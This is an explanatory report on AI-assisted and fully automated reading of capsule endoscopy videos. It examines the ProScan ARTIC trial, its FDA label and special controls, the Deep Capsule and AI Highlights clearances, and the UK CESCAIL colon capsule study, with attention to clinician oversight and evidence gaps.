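# From AI-assisted to fully automated reading in endoscopy: oversight, accountability and evidence

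## What semi-automated and fully automated reading mean

Endoscopy is the examination of the inside of the body, most often the digestive tract, with a small camera. In colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube through the rectum and steers it along the large bowel while watching a live picture. The tube also carries instruments, so the doctor can take a tissue sample or remove a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall that sometimes turns into cancer) during the same procedure. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which films the gut as the bowel's movements carry it along. A clinician makes the diagnosis afterwards by reviewing the video on a computer, which is called "reading".

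Doctors use capsules mainly for the small bowel, which ordinary endoscopes reach only with difficulty. The usual reasons are suspected bleeding, Crohn's disease, tumours and coeliac disease. Newer capsules also film the colon. A capsule cannot take tissue or remove a polyp, so a patient with a suspicious finding may still need a colonoscopy or another procedure (Lei, Nia and colleagues, 2023, *Clinicians’ Guide to Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*).

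Software is now used in both colonoscopy and capsule endoscopy. In colonoscopy, it can draw a box around a suspected polyp on the live video (computer-aided detection, or CADe) or suggest what type of polyp it is (computer-aided diagnosis, or CADx). In capsule endoscopy, it analyses the recorded video and marks or selects images. Reading is AI-assisted as long as a clinician makes the diagnosis. In fully automated reading, the software's result is accepted without a clinician first checking that examination.

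### Why a capsule video is hard to read

A small-bowel capsule records 8 to 10 hours of video, according to *Gastroenterologist-level Identification of Small Bowel Diseases and Normal Variants by Capsule Endoscopy* (Ding et al., 2019). A colon capsule, which has a camera at each end, records more than 50,000 images. Readers play the recordings back far faster than the capsule made them. *New Generation Express View*, a study of software that shortens capsule videos, reports a mean reading time of 50 to 75 minutes, with a range from 30 minutes to two hours.

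Most of those images show normal bowel, and a lesion may appear in only a handful. Lei and colleagues describe playback at 8 to 15 images a second for colon capsules. At that speed, a lesion captured in three images is on screen for less than half a second. Readers miss more when they speed up the playback to save time, but at a careful speed they have to concentrate for an hour on images that hardly change.

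*New Generation Express View* cites an experiment in which experienced readers detected about 20% fewer lesions after their first video of the sitting. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, but the experiment's fatigue tests did not track the readers' accuracy, so the cause is less certain than the drop. *The Future of Minimally Invasive GI and Capsule Diagnostics (REFLECT), October 2024*, a meeting report, notes a similar problem in colonoscopy, where endoscopists find fewer precancerous polyps over successive procedures. People are therefore comparing software against human reading that itself misses a fair number of lesions.

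### From image to score to flag

The programs are mostly convolutional neural networks, a type of software that learns from examples to sort pictures. A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers (Lei et al.). The network slides small filters across these grids. Its early layers respond to points, lines and edges, later layers combine those into shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as "polyp".

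The network learns its filters during training. Developers show it images that experts have labelled, measure how far its scores are from the labels, and let the program adjust its internal numbers to shrink the gap. They then test it on images it has never processed. The network learns whatever features distinguish one label from another, and these may not be signs of the disease. Lei and colleagues mention a network for ankle X-rays that identified fractures by the arrows radiographers had drawn next to them.

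To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores above it. In one colon capsule study that Lei and colleagues summarise, a threshold of 0.35 caught 79.0% of the test images with polyps or cancers and correctly passed 87.0% of the normal ones. With the same network, a lower threshold would have caught more lesions but flagged more normal bowel, so choosing a threshold means deciding which error to prefer.

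If the software wrongly flagged 13% of normal images, a healthy patient's video of 50,000 images would contain 6,500 false flags. Even at 1%, it would contain 500. (False flags come in clumps because consecutive images resemble each other, but the scale is about right.) Accuracy per image is therefore a poor guide to accuracy per patient. A program that must give one answer for a whole examination needs a rule for combining thousands of image scores. One that only prepares images for a clinician can use a simpler method, and some products rank the images and show a fixed number of the top-ranked ones.

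### Four ways to divide the work

In full-video reading with prompts, the clinician watches the entire video with the software's marks on it. The clinician can therefore catch any of the software's errors, whether by dismissing a box around a bubble or by noticing an ulcer that has no box. The open-source program SEE-AI works this way. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, found that it improved lesion detection and shortened reading time. However, having to watch the whole video limits how much time the clinician can save.

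Selected-image reading removes that limit. In this semi-automated read, the software picks out the images it scores as suspicious, and the clinician looks only at those. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, a systematic review, tabulates software reading modes that cut reading time from 71 to 13 minutes in one study and from 39.7 to 19.7 minutes in another. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a more recent multicentre study in which AI-assisted reading took 203 seconds on average.

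In this arrangement, the clinician can dismiss false flags and correct the label when the software has misnamed a real finding. If the software passes over an image showing a lesion, the clinician will miss the lesion unless they have some reason to open the full video, and the selected images don't provide one. Researchers sometimes ask whether AI should be the "first reader" or the "second reader". *Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy and artificial intelligence* (2021) called the question unsettled and noted that most evaluations had put the software first.

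The same program can be used in either arrangement. CapsoVision (2026), a capsule manufacturer, announced in September that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its AI Highlights tool, which marks suspect images and moves them forward for the physician. The company says the tool is meant to shorten review time and does not replace the gastroenterologist's interpretation. For the tool's international launch in August, it described the marked images as supporting assessment "as part of the complete study". However, a physician can either go on to watch the complete study or stop after the marked images. The choice depends on the instructions, the time available and the physician's habits, and hardly at all on the algorithm.

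Rule-out divides patients, rather than images, between the software and clinicians. The software alone clears the examinations it scores as normal, and clinicians read the rest. Clinicians can correct errors in the examinations they read much as in ordinary reading. No clinician looks at any image from a cleared examination, so a lesion the software misses remains undetected. Selected-image reading differs from this less than it sounds, because when the software selects nothing suspicious from a video, the clinician signs the report without any evidence that could contradict the software.

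In a fully automated read, the clinician sees the result, perhaps with a few illustrative images, only after it has taken effect. Nobody corrects false alarms or misses beforehand, so they come to light later, if at all, through a follow-up test, an audit or the patient's symptoms. *Artificial intelligence in capsule endoscopy* (George, Tan, Kovoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 publications and described AI as a supplementary observer for now that could develop into an autonomous reader. It considered AI's misses more serious than its false alarms, since a false alarm leads to worry and extra tests while a miss can delay treatment.

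### Automated steering is something else

In this field, "fully automated" can also describe how a capsule is steered. In the wide cavity of the stomach, the gut's own movement does not reliably carry a capsule past every surface, so some systems steer it with a magnet outside the body. *Capsule Endoscopy for Gastric Evaluation* describes a system in which the patient drinks about a litre of water, takes a gas-producing powder, swallows the capsule and lies on a bed while a robotic arm moves the magnet. An operator can guide the arm with a joystick, or the system can move it automatically.

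*Fully automated magnetically controlled capsule endoscopy for examination of the stomach* (2021) tested the automatic version on 114 patients in two hospitals in Chongqing. The main outcome was whether the capsule filmed all six landmarks of the stomach. It did so in every patient, taking about 19 minutes, compared with 5 for a conventional gastroscopy. Because this result concerns only filming, it doesn't show whether software can make the diagnosis.

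*A new artificial intelligence system for both stomach and small-bowel capsule endoscopy* (2024) reports on examinations in which the steering was fully automated and the reading was semi-automated. The validation set consisted of 342 "fully automated" magnetic examinations, which endoscopists then read. Software reduced the images for review from about 44,300 to about 870 per examination, and the endoscopists took nine and a half minutes per video.

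### How to score a reading

Sensitivity is the share of patients with disease whom a reading classifies as abnormal. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as normal. To calculate either, researchers need a reference standard, the method they accept as showing who has a lesion. The strongest is laboratory analysis of tissue. Capsule studies often lack it because, as George and colleagues note, taking a biopsy from the small bowel requires an invasive procedure. Many studies use an expert panel instead. If the panel reviews only findings from at least one of the readings, the study counts a lesion that every reading missed as healthy bowel and overestimates the sensitivity of every reading.

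Diagnostic yield is the share of all examined patients in whom a reading reports a relevant finding. It is easy to measure because it needs no reference standard, but it is also easy to misread because false positives raise it as well as true ones.

Standalone performance is the accuracy of the software with no clinician involved. It differs from the accuracy of a clinician who uses the software, and published summaries do not always make clear which they report. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a 2026 review, gives "AI-assisted" capsule endoscopy a pooled sensitivity of 92.4% and a specificity of 53.7%, against 86.0% and 99.8% for conventional reading. A specificity of 53.7% would mean that nearly half of healthy patients received a false positive result. That looks more like the software's unreviewed output than the results after clinicians had checked it, though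 the label "AI-assisted" is not enough to confirm this.

### An invented example

For selected-image reading, a simple approximation links the software's performance to that of the team:

team sensitivity = software sensitivity × the share of correctly flagged patients whom the clinician confirms

Neither factor can exceed 100%, so the team can never be more sensitive than the software. The formula is an approximation because a clinician may occasionally spot a real lesion in an image the software selected for a wrong reason. Full-video reading adds a second term, which is the share of patients the software missed multiplied by the share of those patients whom the clinician finds unaided.

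In this invented example, 1,000 people have a capsule examination and 400 of them have a lesion. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, so it flags 380 of the 400, misses 20, and raises false alarms in 240 of the 600 patients without a lesion. The clinician confirms 97% of the true flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones. If the clinician watches the full video, they also find the lesions in half of the 20 patients the software missed, and add no new false alarms.

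| Arrangement | Patients with lesions found (of 400) | False alarms (of 600) | Examinations with no clinician check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-video reading with prompts | about 379 | 12 | 0 |
| Selected-image reading | about 369 | 12 | 0 |
| Rule-out | about 369 | 12 | 380 |
| Fully automated read | 380 | 240 | 1,000 |

The software alone finds the most lesions because clinicians here wrongly dismiss about 11 of its true flags and, even when they watch the whole video, find only 10 of the 20 lesions it missed. They would have to find 57% of those missed lesions to match the software. Judged by sensitivity alone, adding a clinician would therefore seem to make the reading worse.

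Without a clinician, 620 patients receive an abnormal result, and 240 of those results are wrong. The diagnostic yield would be 62% in a group where only 40% are ill. If a clinician reviews the selected images, false alarms fall from 240 to 12. The 20 patients the software missed stay missed however careful the clinician is, because the clinician sees only the images the software selected.

This also affects where developers should set the threshold. When a clinician will check the flags, a false one takes a few seconds to dismiss and a miss is permanent, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept a specificity like the 60% in the example. The same setting would be a poor choice for a fully automated read, where each false alarm reaches a patient. When disease is rarer, a larger share of abnormal results are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients had a lesion, the software alone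 would find 95 of them and raise 360 false alarms, so about four in five abnormal results would be wrong. Good results from selected-image reading therefore don't carry over to the same software working alone.

The rule-out row is based on the simplifying assumption that clinicians review flagged examinations exactly as they do in selected-image reading. If they watched those videos in full, they might confirm more than 97% of the true flags, but the software would still have cleared 380 patients, including the 20 with missed lesions.

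The least certain of the invented numbers is the share of missed lesions that the clinician recovers from the full video, set here at half. Toth and Koulaouzidis (2026), in *Open‐Source Artificial Intelligence in Small‐Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a letter about the SEE-AI study, observe that the software had flagged every lesion the readers found with its help. There may have been no other lesions to find, but the letter raises the more worrying possibility of automation bias, in which readers come to depend on the prompts and stop searching the rest of the picture. If the recovered share were zero, full-video reading in the example would find 369 patients, the same as selected-image reading, and would take much longer.

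## The ProScan capsule reader: its trial and its US label

NaviCam ProScan, from the Chinese manufacturer Ankon Technologies and the US company AnX Robotica, is software for selected-image reading of small-bowel capsule videos. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first product in a new category, software that analyses capsule videos, and at least one later product has reached the US market by comparison with it. Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024) reported the main clinical evidence, a European trial called ARTIC, in *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*. The trial tested a different way of working from the one specified in the US label, so ProScan is a useful case for seeing how much of a reading the clinician actually oversees.

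### Two readings of each video

The ARTIC team enrolled 137 adults with suspected small-bowel bleeding, meaning that they had anaemia and that endoscopy from both ends had found no cause. Four dropped out. One could not swallow the capsule, two had incomplete records, and in one case the ProScan function failed and left the second reader with nothing to read. The analysis covers the other 133. (Leaving out the failed case makes sense in a comparison of readers. In a study of a fully automated read, it would have to count as a failure.)

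Twenty-two readers took part, each of whom had read at least 500 capsule videos. A reader at the patient's own hospital first watched the video with ProScan switched off, at 10 images a second through the small bowel. The team then anonymised the video and sent it to another centre, chosen at random. A second reader there, who did not know the first result, opened it with ProScan switched on. The software showed only the images in which it had marked something with a blue box. This cut the average number of images from 28,810 to 1,199. The second reader watched these at 2 to 5 images a second and made the diagnosis.

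The standard reading always came first, and its reader had the patient's full medical history, which if anything should have helped that reading. Different people did the two readings, and the team did not measure how much these readers would have differed regardless of the method.

Spada and colleagues report a network of 14 centres in seven countries, but FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, the agency's public summary of its decision, gives seven centres. The readers and adjudicators in the paper's author list worked at 14 different hospitals, so 14 looks right, and FDA's figure is probably the number of countries.

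### More patients with lesions, but mostly minor ones

The trial graded lesions by bleeding potential, with P2 being high and P1 moderate, and did not count P0 lesions. Standard reading found a P1 or P2 lesion in 83 of the 133 patients (62.4%), and AI-assisted reading found one in 98 (73.7%). A board of five experts, which served as the reference standard, found one in 105. The paper's abstract gives 82 for standard reading, but the percentage and the detailed results match 83. Mean reading time for the small bowel fell from 33 minutes 42 seconds with standard reading to 3 minutes 50 seconds with AI assistance.

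The team aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the share of patients in whom AI-assisted reading found lesions would be at most one percentage point lower than with standard reading. The share was 11.3 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 19.0), so AI-assisted reading was better on this measure as well as faster.

However, 12 of the 15 extra patients had only P1 lesions. Standard readers found P2 lesions, the type most likely to explain the bleeding, in 55 patients, and AI-assisted readers found them in 58. The confidence interval ran from 3.8 points worse to 8.3 points better with AI assistance, so the trial did not establish per-patient non-inferiority for P2 lesions. It did so only when the team counted individual P2 lesions, of which standard readers found 98 out of 123 and AI-assisted readers found 108. Spada and colleagues note that P1 includes red spots on the bowel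 lining, which specialists now consider irrelevant, and accept that the clinical value of finding more P1 lesions is unknown.

The saving in time is much more secure. A ninefold difference is too large for reader variation or the fixed order to account for.

### Seven patients with a box around the lesion

AI-assisted readers missed seven patients whom the board called positive, all with P2 lesions. Five had angiectasias (fragile, widened blood vessels in the bowel wall), one had an ulcer and one had a blood clot. ProScan had selected each lesion and drawn a box around it, but the reader had passed over it.

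ProScan flagged all 105 positive patients and the readers confirmed 93.3% of them, so all the missed patients were missed by the readers. The pattern was nearly the same for individual lesions. AI-assisted readers missed 44 of 364 lesions, and 42 of those were in the shortened video. ProScan had left out the other two, a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and a red spot.

The trial was not designed to explain why experts overlook a lesion with a box around it. One possible reason is that every image in the shortened video has a box, so readers can't use the boxes to pick out which images deserve a second look. Reading speed may also matter. If nearly all of the 1,199 images came from the small bowel, the mean reading time implies a speed of about five images a second, the fastest the protocol allowed.

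ProScan would have found all 105 patients with a relevant lesion, but this does not show that it should have reported the results itself, because a program that flagged all 133 patients would also have had a sensitivity of 100%. The board identified 28 patients with no relevant lesion, and nobody counted how many of them ProScan had flagged. FDA describes the number of false positives from the software in this trial as unknown.

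### The board and the missing false positives

Neither reading produced a false positive, which would be extraordinary if the reference standard had been independent. The two readings disagreed about 29 patients. AI-assisted reading alone found lesions in 22 of them, and standard reading alone in seven. The board accepted the positive reading in all 29 cases. It added no patient whom both readers had called normal, so its list of 105 patients is the two readers' lists combined, as is its list of 364 lesions.

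Under this reference standard, no finding can count as a false positive. The board may have been right every time, because experienced readers seldom report an ulcer that isn't there. But identifying a red spot is a matter of judgement, and there was little evidence to check the board's verdicts against, because doctors did not routinely follow up with deep enteroscopy, in which a long endoscope reaches into the small bowel. The specificity of 100% therefore shows little more than that the board agreed with the readers. If the board accepted positive findings too readily, that favoured the reading that reported more of them.

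The same problem affects ProScan's reported sensitivity of 99.5% per lesion. AI-assisted readers could only find lesions that the software had selected, so all 320 they found automatically count as successes for the software. A fairer test uses the 236 lesions that standard readers found with the software switched off. ProScan selected 234 of these (99.2%), which is still excellent. Its performance on lesions that an expert misses remains unknown.

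The board's independence is also open to question. FDA states that the board's five members were among the trial's 22 readers. The paper's contributor statement lists 18 readers, none of whom sat on the board, so the overlap may be smaller than FDA describes. Board members did not know which centre or reader a report came from, but they included Spada, who designed the study, and Piccirelli, who carried out the formal analysis. Three of the five received fees from AnX Robotica for the adjudication. An outside panel reading each video without the earlier reports would have been a stronger reference standard. These problems affect the comparison between 83 and 98 less than the absolute figures, because the same board judged both readings.

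### ProScan without a clinician

The FDA's summary also covers a bench test of the software alone. The developers ran ProScan on data from 218 patients and compared its output with expert labels.

| | Experts: abnormal (129) | Experts: normal (89) |
|---|---|---|
| ProScan: abnormal | 127 | 56 |
| ProScan: normal | 2 | 33 |

The sensitivity is 98% and the specificity 37%. Used alone, the software would have flagged 56 of 89 healthy patients as abnormal, and nearly a third of its abnormal results would have been false. It would also have classed 35 examinations as normal, two of them wrongly, which matters for the rule-out proposal in a later section. If it performed the same way on the 28 ARTIC patients without lesions, it would have flagged about 18 of them.

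For single images, the specificity was 97.5%. The patient-level figure was only 37% because the test counted a patient as abnormal if even one image scored as abnormal, which FDA calls a worst-case assumption. A stricter rule, such as requiring several suspicious images in a row, would clear more healthy patients but probably miss more ill ones, so the 37% depends on the rule as well as the network. The 37% could also be too high, because FDA does not make clear whether it came from complete videos. The image test used 18,733 images, or about 86 per patient if they came from the same 218 people. If the patient-level result came from samples this small, false alarms would be more common in practice.

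All the data for training and bench testing came from eight institutions in China, and every patient in the lesion-detection sets was Asian. Their mean age was about 48, compared with 66.5 in ARTIC. FDA notes that some types of lesion may be more common in some ethnic groups, and that the two studies together offer only a basic check of whether the software works across populations. FDA also describes training on 1,476 patients, while Spada and colleagues describe 1,970, from an earlier study at 77 centres. The two documents may refer to different versions of the software, but neither explains the difference.

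ProScan can also miss a lesion by mistaking the small bowel for another organ. A separate algorithm first identifies the organ in each image, and the lesion detector runs only on the stretch identified as small bowel. In the bench test, experts labelled 3,366 images as small bowel, and the software's top classification for 380 of them was another organ, usually the stomach. FDA reports a sensitivity of over 99% for this task, but that figure uses a separately optimised threshold for each organ. The software also uses the order of the images to place the boundaries between organs, which should correct isolated errors, and FDA considers the risk minimal. However, a lesion just past the stomach could still fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and ARTIC did not test this function.

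FDA states that the standalone performance of ProScan in the clinical study "has not been established". FDA is right, despite the published sensitivity of 99.5%, because that figure depends on findings that the software helped to produce, and there is no accompanying specificity.

### What the label asks of the clinician

The US indications make the clinician responsible for assessing ProScan's findings "through review of the entire video, as clinically appropriate". The list of limitations omits "as clinically appropriate" and requires the clinician to "always carefully review the entire video". FDA's device description mentions an option to display only the selected images, but adds that the clinician must still assess the whole small-bowel video.

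ARTIC's AI-assisted readers finished in under four minutes because they saw only about 4% of the images. FDA relied on those reading times when it weighed ProScan's benefits against its risks. A clinician who reviewed the selected images and then watched the entire video at the trial's standard pace would need more than 37 minutes, longer than without the software. The second pass might be faster in practice, but the trial provides no evidence on that.

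FDA also cites a smaller study in which two reviewers in China read videos from 87 patients, and their mean reading time fell from 58 minutes to 21 with the software. Twenty-one minutes would be long enough to view much more than the selected images, but FDA does not describe how the reviewers used the software, so the study does not show whether they did.

"As clinically appropriate" can be read as allowing the reader to open the full video only when the selected images do not explain the patient's condition. That rule is workable when a patient has severe anaemia and the software selects no images, because the reader knows that something is missing. It works badly when the software selects a harmless red spot and leaves out a tumour, because the reader then has an explanation, however weak, and little reason to open the full video.

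Full review is arguably not worth the effort. Across the 133 patients in ARTIC, it would have taken about 66 more hours of expert time and recovered the two lesions that ProScan had left out of its selection, neither of which changed whether the patient counted as positive. A slower second look at the selected images could have recovered 42 lesions and all seven missed patients. On this evidence, the label directs clinicians' effort to the check that would have recovered the fewest missed lesions.

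That argument assumes readers, patients and lesions like those in ARTIC. The FDA notes that the trial's readers were highly experienced and that overreliance may be a bigger problem among clinicians who have read few capsule videos. About two-thirds of the patients had vascular lesions. Spada and colleagues did not study patients with Crohn's disease, inherited polyp syndromes or suspected tumours, where the decisive finding may be a single mass under a normal-looking surface. There is decent evidence for selected-image reading by experts investigating suspected bleeding, but very little for other readers or conditions.

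The clinician is therefore formally responsible for the entire video but may have seen only a twenty-fifth of it. Someone auditing the report afterwards could not tell whether the clinician had watched all of it or only that fraction, unless the software records what the reader opened. A later section covers who is liable when a clinician does not follow the label.

### The special controls

ProScan reached the market through De Novo classification, FDA's route for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no equivalent already on sale. The decision created a new regulation, 21 CFR 876.1540, and put the device type in Class II. Devices in that class must meet "special controls" written for their type, and here they require the maker to do the following:

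- Show with clinical data, collected under the expected conditions of use, that the device works in the patients it is meant for. The test data must come from different sites than the training data, and the maker must justify the reference standard, report results by patient, lesion and image as relevant, break them down by subgroup, and report adverse events. FDA also expects data from after the launch, unless it decides that the evidence before launch is enough.
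- Test the algorithm with no clinician involved.
- Verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards and describe its limitations.
- Show that any hardware is safe.
- Warn users against overreliance. The label must tell clinicians to review findings "or the lack thereof", and must state that the device is not a standalone diagnostic device and does not replace clinical decision-making. It must also summarise the test results.

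No study of ProScan met both the requirement for different sites and the requirement for testing without a clinician. ARTIC used new sites but did not properly measure the software alone. The bench test measured the software alone, but on patients from the same pool of Chinese institutions that supplied the training data. Anyone considering a fully automated read would first want to see a study that meets both requirements.

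FDA dealt with this by ordering another study. In a corrected order, FDA (2024) requires the manufacturer to compare ProScan plus a physician with unassisted reading, and also to report the software's output before the physician's input. The manufacturer had 30 days to submit a protocol, and FDA expected to approve it within 60. The manufacturer must enrol all patients within 24 months of that approval. If FDA kept to that schedule, enrolment could run until about February 2027, and the results may not appear until later that year. Meanwhile, AnX Robotica (2026) issued a press release in October promoting the performance results from its original FDA submission.

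FDA's table of risks lists overreliance as a separate hazard, with clinical testing, surveillance and labelling as the measures against it. The controls do not require the software to make the full video the default, withhold the report until someone has watched the video, or record whether anyone did. Protection against overreliance therefore depends on busy people following a warning that adds half an hour of work per patient.

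### Deep Capsule and AI Highlights

Once a device category exists, a later product can enter it through 510(k) clearance if its maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. DigestAID, a Portuguese company, named ProScan as the comparison device for its Deep Capsule software. FDA received the application in March 2025 and cleared the software on 12 March 2026. Deep Capsule's indications match ProScan's almost word for word, including the phrase "as clinically appropriate".

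Innolitics, which runs a searchable copy of FDA's device records, lists a patient-level sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 12.5% for Deep Capsule. The detailed results in the same record show that these figures are for clinicians using the software, not for the software alone. Fifteen gastroenterologists read 330 examinations from seven centres in Portugal, Spain, Brazil and the United States, and five separate experts served as the board. With Deep Capsule, the readers correctly identified 282 of 290 patients with lesions but called 35 of the 40 normal patients abnormal.

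| Reader | ProScan | Deep Capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, bench test | 127 of 129 abnormal and 33 of 89 normal patients correct | 253 of 264 abnormal and 6 of 8 normal patients correct |
| Software alone, clinical study | Selected a lesion in all 105 positive patients; false positives not counted | Flagged all 330 patients |
| Clinicians with the software | 98 of 105 and 28 of 28 | 282 of 290 and 5 of 40 |
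| Clinicians without it | 83 of 105 and 28 of 28 | 221 of 290 and 10 of 40 |

The standalone specificity in the bench test is 75%, which sounds respectable until one sees that there were only eight normal patients. The confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%. In the clinical study the software flagged every examination, so its specificity was zero. DigestAID's table for that result divides the patients into 317 abnormal and 13 normal, which does not match the board's 290 and 40, but the conclusion is the same with either reference. As a fully automated reader at this setting, Deep Capsule would have called everyone ill. (The last table in the submission also gives unassisted readers 10 false positives instead of 30, apparently because someone swapped two cells. The other tables agree on 30.)

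Readers using the software had 35 false positives, but unassisted readers had 30. Most of these came from Brazil, where readers called 28 of 29 normal patients abnormal both with and without the software. Since two sets of specialists disagreed with the board so consistently, they and the board most likely differed on what counts as a relevant lesion. Among the 11 normal patients outside Brazil, readers wrongly called two abnormal without the software and seven with it. That would be expected if the software's flags were persuading readers, but 11 patients are far too few to settle the question.

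ARTIC had no false positives and the Deep Capsule study had dozens, and each study's number was similar with and without AI. This suggests that much of the difference came from the studies' boards. Deep Capsule's board was separate from the readers and often overruled them, while ARTIC's board never overruled a positive finding.

Deep Capsule's results also show that diagnostic yield can be misleading. The study's main result was a yield of 96.1% with the software and 76.1% without it, which DigestAID presented as proof of non-inferiority. The board found lesions in 87.9% of patients, so readers using the software reported lesions in more patients than actually had them. All 118 patients from the US centre had a lesion according to the board, so the study provides no information about false alarms in American patients. More than a fifth of the examinations were for Crohn's disease, although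 the product's indication is suspected bleeding.

In this study, clinicians reviewed both the software's report and the capsule video, which is closer to the label's instructions than ARTIC's method was. DigestAID reports that reading time fell significantly but gives no figure in minutes, so it is hard to judge how much time the software still saves when clinicians follow the label. The software marked about 2,460 images per examination, and nearly three-quarters of those marks were wrong. DigestAID states that it completed all performance validation before clearance.

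Innolitics' listing of the category, *QZF · Gastrointestinal Capsule Endoscopy Analysis Software Device*, showed only ProScan and Deep Capsule until CapsoVision's AI Highlights gained clearance on 25 September 2026. AI Highlights is also for videos recorded because of suspected small-bowel bleeding, but it covers children over two as well as adults. CapsoVision published no accuracy figures when it announced the clearance. When it applied for clearance, CapsoVision (2025) had promised better detection of significant disease as well as shorter reviews. After clearance, it said the tool's specific purpose was to save time, and said only that such tools "may help improve reading performance".

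The stated purpose of all three products is to save the clinician time. Even ProScan, which had a higher yield in a trial, is not indicated for finding more lesions.

### Why a fully automated claim would be a new intended use

A maker could turn any of these programs into a fully automated reader without changing the algorithm. It would only need to add a rule that converts the image scores into a result, and report that result. But under US law, a device's intended use matters as much as its code, and a 510(k) clearance requires the device to have the same intended use as the product it is compared with.

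FDA defines this type of software as producing outputs that "aid the clinician" and are "for clinician review". A fully automated reader would fall outside that definition. It also could not carry the label that the special controls prescribe, because that label must state that the device is not a standalone diagnostic device. The maker would need a new De Novo request or premarket approval, the more demanding route that FDA uses for high-risk devices. The same would apply to a rule-out product for the examinations it cleared.

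This distinction is more than a formality because it determines what the maker has to prove, even though the present rules already let a clinician sign a normal report on the basis that the software selected no images, at least if "as clinically appropriate" means what it seems to. FDA accepted a specificity of 37% for an aid on the explicit ground that clinicians would sort out the false positives. A maker that removed the clinician would have to show an acceptable specificity for the software alone, in the patients who would receive its results.

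A fully automated reader would also have to judge whether an examination was complete and the bowel clean enough. The existing studies left this task to people without drawing attention to it, and none of these bench tests covered it. In ARTIC, the capsule failed to reach the colon in 21 of 133 patients, and readers judged the bowel inadequately clean in about a quarter. A clinician can write that an examination was incomplete and should be repeated. If software finds no lesion in half a video, it must also detect that the other half is missing, or it will report a healthy bowel.

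### Whether patients do better

ARTIC measured lesions detected and reading time, but Spada and colleagues state that they did not evaluate clinical outcomes. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding* searched for studies from 2015 to September 2025 that compared AI-assisted with conventional reading. It found eight, including ARTIC, and the seven that reported patient numbers had 679 patients in total. None of the eight measured how soon patients received a diagnosis or treatment, how many needed transfusions, how often they bled again or returned to hospital, or what their care cost beyond the reading.

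The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for shorter reading times and low for diagnostic yield, where results were mixed. Yield improved in ARTIC, a newer program that shortens the video did about as well as standard reading, and an earlier version of that program had a sensitivity 11.1 points lower. The reviewers judged ARTIC to have a moderate risk of bias. They had not registered their protocol in PROSPERO, the usual public register for such reviews, but this hardly weakens the finding that outcome data are absent, because that finding is simple.

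The review also calculates from ARTIC's reading times that a reader could complete 126 examinations in eight hours with AI assistance, instead of 14. Nobody in the trial read that many in a day, and the seven misses happened among experts reading for a study. The ARTIC result therefore does not show how accurate readers would be if hospitals used the saved time to give each of them many more patients.

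An extra finding helps a patient only if it leads to a better outcome. Treating an angiectasia earlier may spare the patient a transfusion, but finding a red spot may lead to another invasive procedure with no benefit. In ARTIC, AI-assisted reading added 12 patients with only P1 lesions and a net three with P2 lesions. To learn whether these extra findings helped, researchers would have to follow patients through enteroscopy, treatment and the next blood count.

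## The CESCAIL study: colon capsules read with AI in the UK

In 2021 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, began a pilot of colon capsules to help clear the backlog of bowel examinations left by the COVID-19 pandemic. It offered the capsules to people with bowel symptoms whose stool test showed little or no blood, which makes cancer less likely. A year later it added people due for a check after having polyps removed. A capsule saves an endoscopist's time, but a clinician still has to read the video. The CESCAIL study tested whether software could shorten that reading without making it less accurate.

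*Study of capsule endoscopy delivery at scale through enhanced artificial intelligence-enabled analysis* (Lei, Tompkins and colleagues, 2023) sets out the protocol. *Diagnostic accuracy of CADe-assisted reading versus clinician reading for polyp detection* (Lei, Parsons and colleagues, 2025), an abstract, reports the main results. Fourteen UK centres recruited 720 adults between November 2021 and September 2024, and the analysis covers 673 of them. The capsule was Medtronic's PillCam COLON 2. Some patients joined before their examination, while for others the team used a video that a clinician had already read.

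### A nurse between the software and the clinician

Each video went through two pathways, with a different clinician in each. In the standard pathway, the clinician read the video and wrote the report. In the AI pathway, the hospital removed the patient's details and sent the video to CorporateHealth International, which owns the AiSPEED software. A trained nurse there reviewed the video with AiSPEED, which looks for polyps, and recorded the findings. The hospital downloaded the findings, and a clinician trained in capsule reading validated them and wrote the report.

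A clinician therefore signs the report in both pathways, but in the AI pathway the software and the nurse go through the video first. The protocol does not specify how much of the video the nurse or the clinician must watch. The clinician can hardly have watched all of it, although the abstract refers to "full-video analysis". AI-assisted reading took 8.7 minutes on average, so watching all 50,000 or more images would have meant taking in about 96 a second. For the clinician, this is close to selected-image reading, with a nurse helping to select the images. The nurse may find a polyp that AiSPEED missed, but may also dismiss a real one before the clinician sees it.

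This arrangement makes the results harder to interpret because the AI pathway used one more trained person than the standard pathway, which had only one. A second person would probably find some extra polyps even without software. CESCAIL had no group in which a nurse pre-read the video without AI, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from AiSPEED. The abstract also gives no figures for the software's performance on its own.

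Patients received only the diagnosis from the standard reading, so the AI pathway did not influence their care. This protected them from the AI pathway's errors but also limited what researchers could learn about those errors.

### Accuracy, yield and reading time

| | Standard reading | AI-assisted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a polyp | 428 of 673 (63.6%) | 475 of 673 (70.6%) |
| Accuracy for polyps needing a follow-up procedure (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) |
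| Mean reading time | 47.3 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Bowel judged clean enough | 78.1% | 74.0% |

The team aimed to show that AI-assisted reading was no more than 7.5 percentage points worse than standard reading. AI-assisted reading was in fact better, and the difference was statistically significant.

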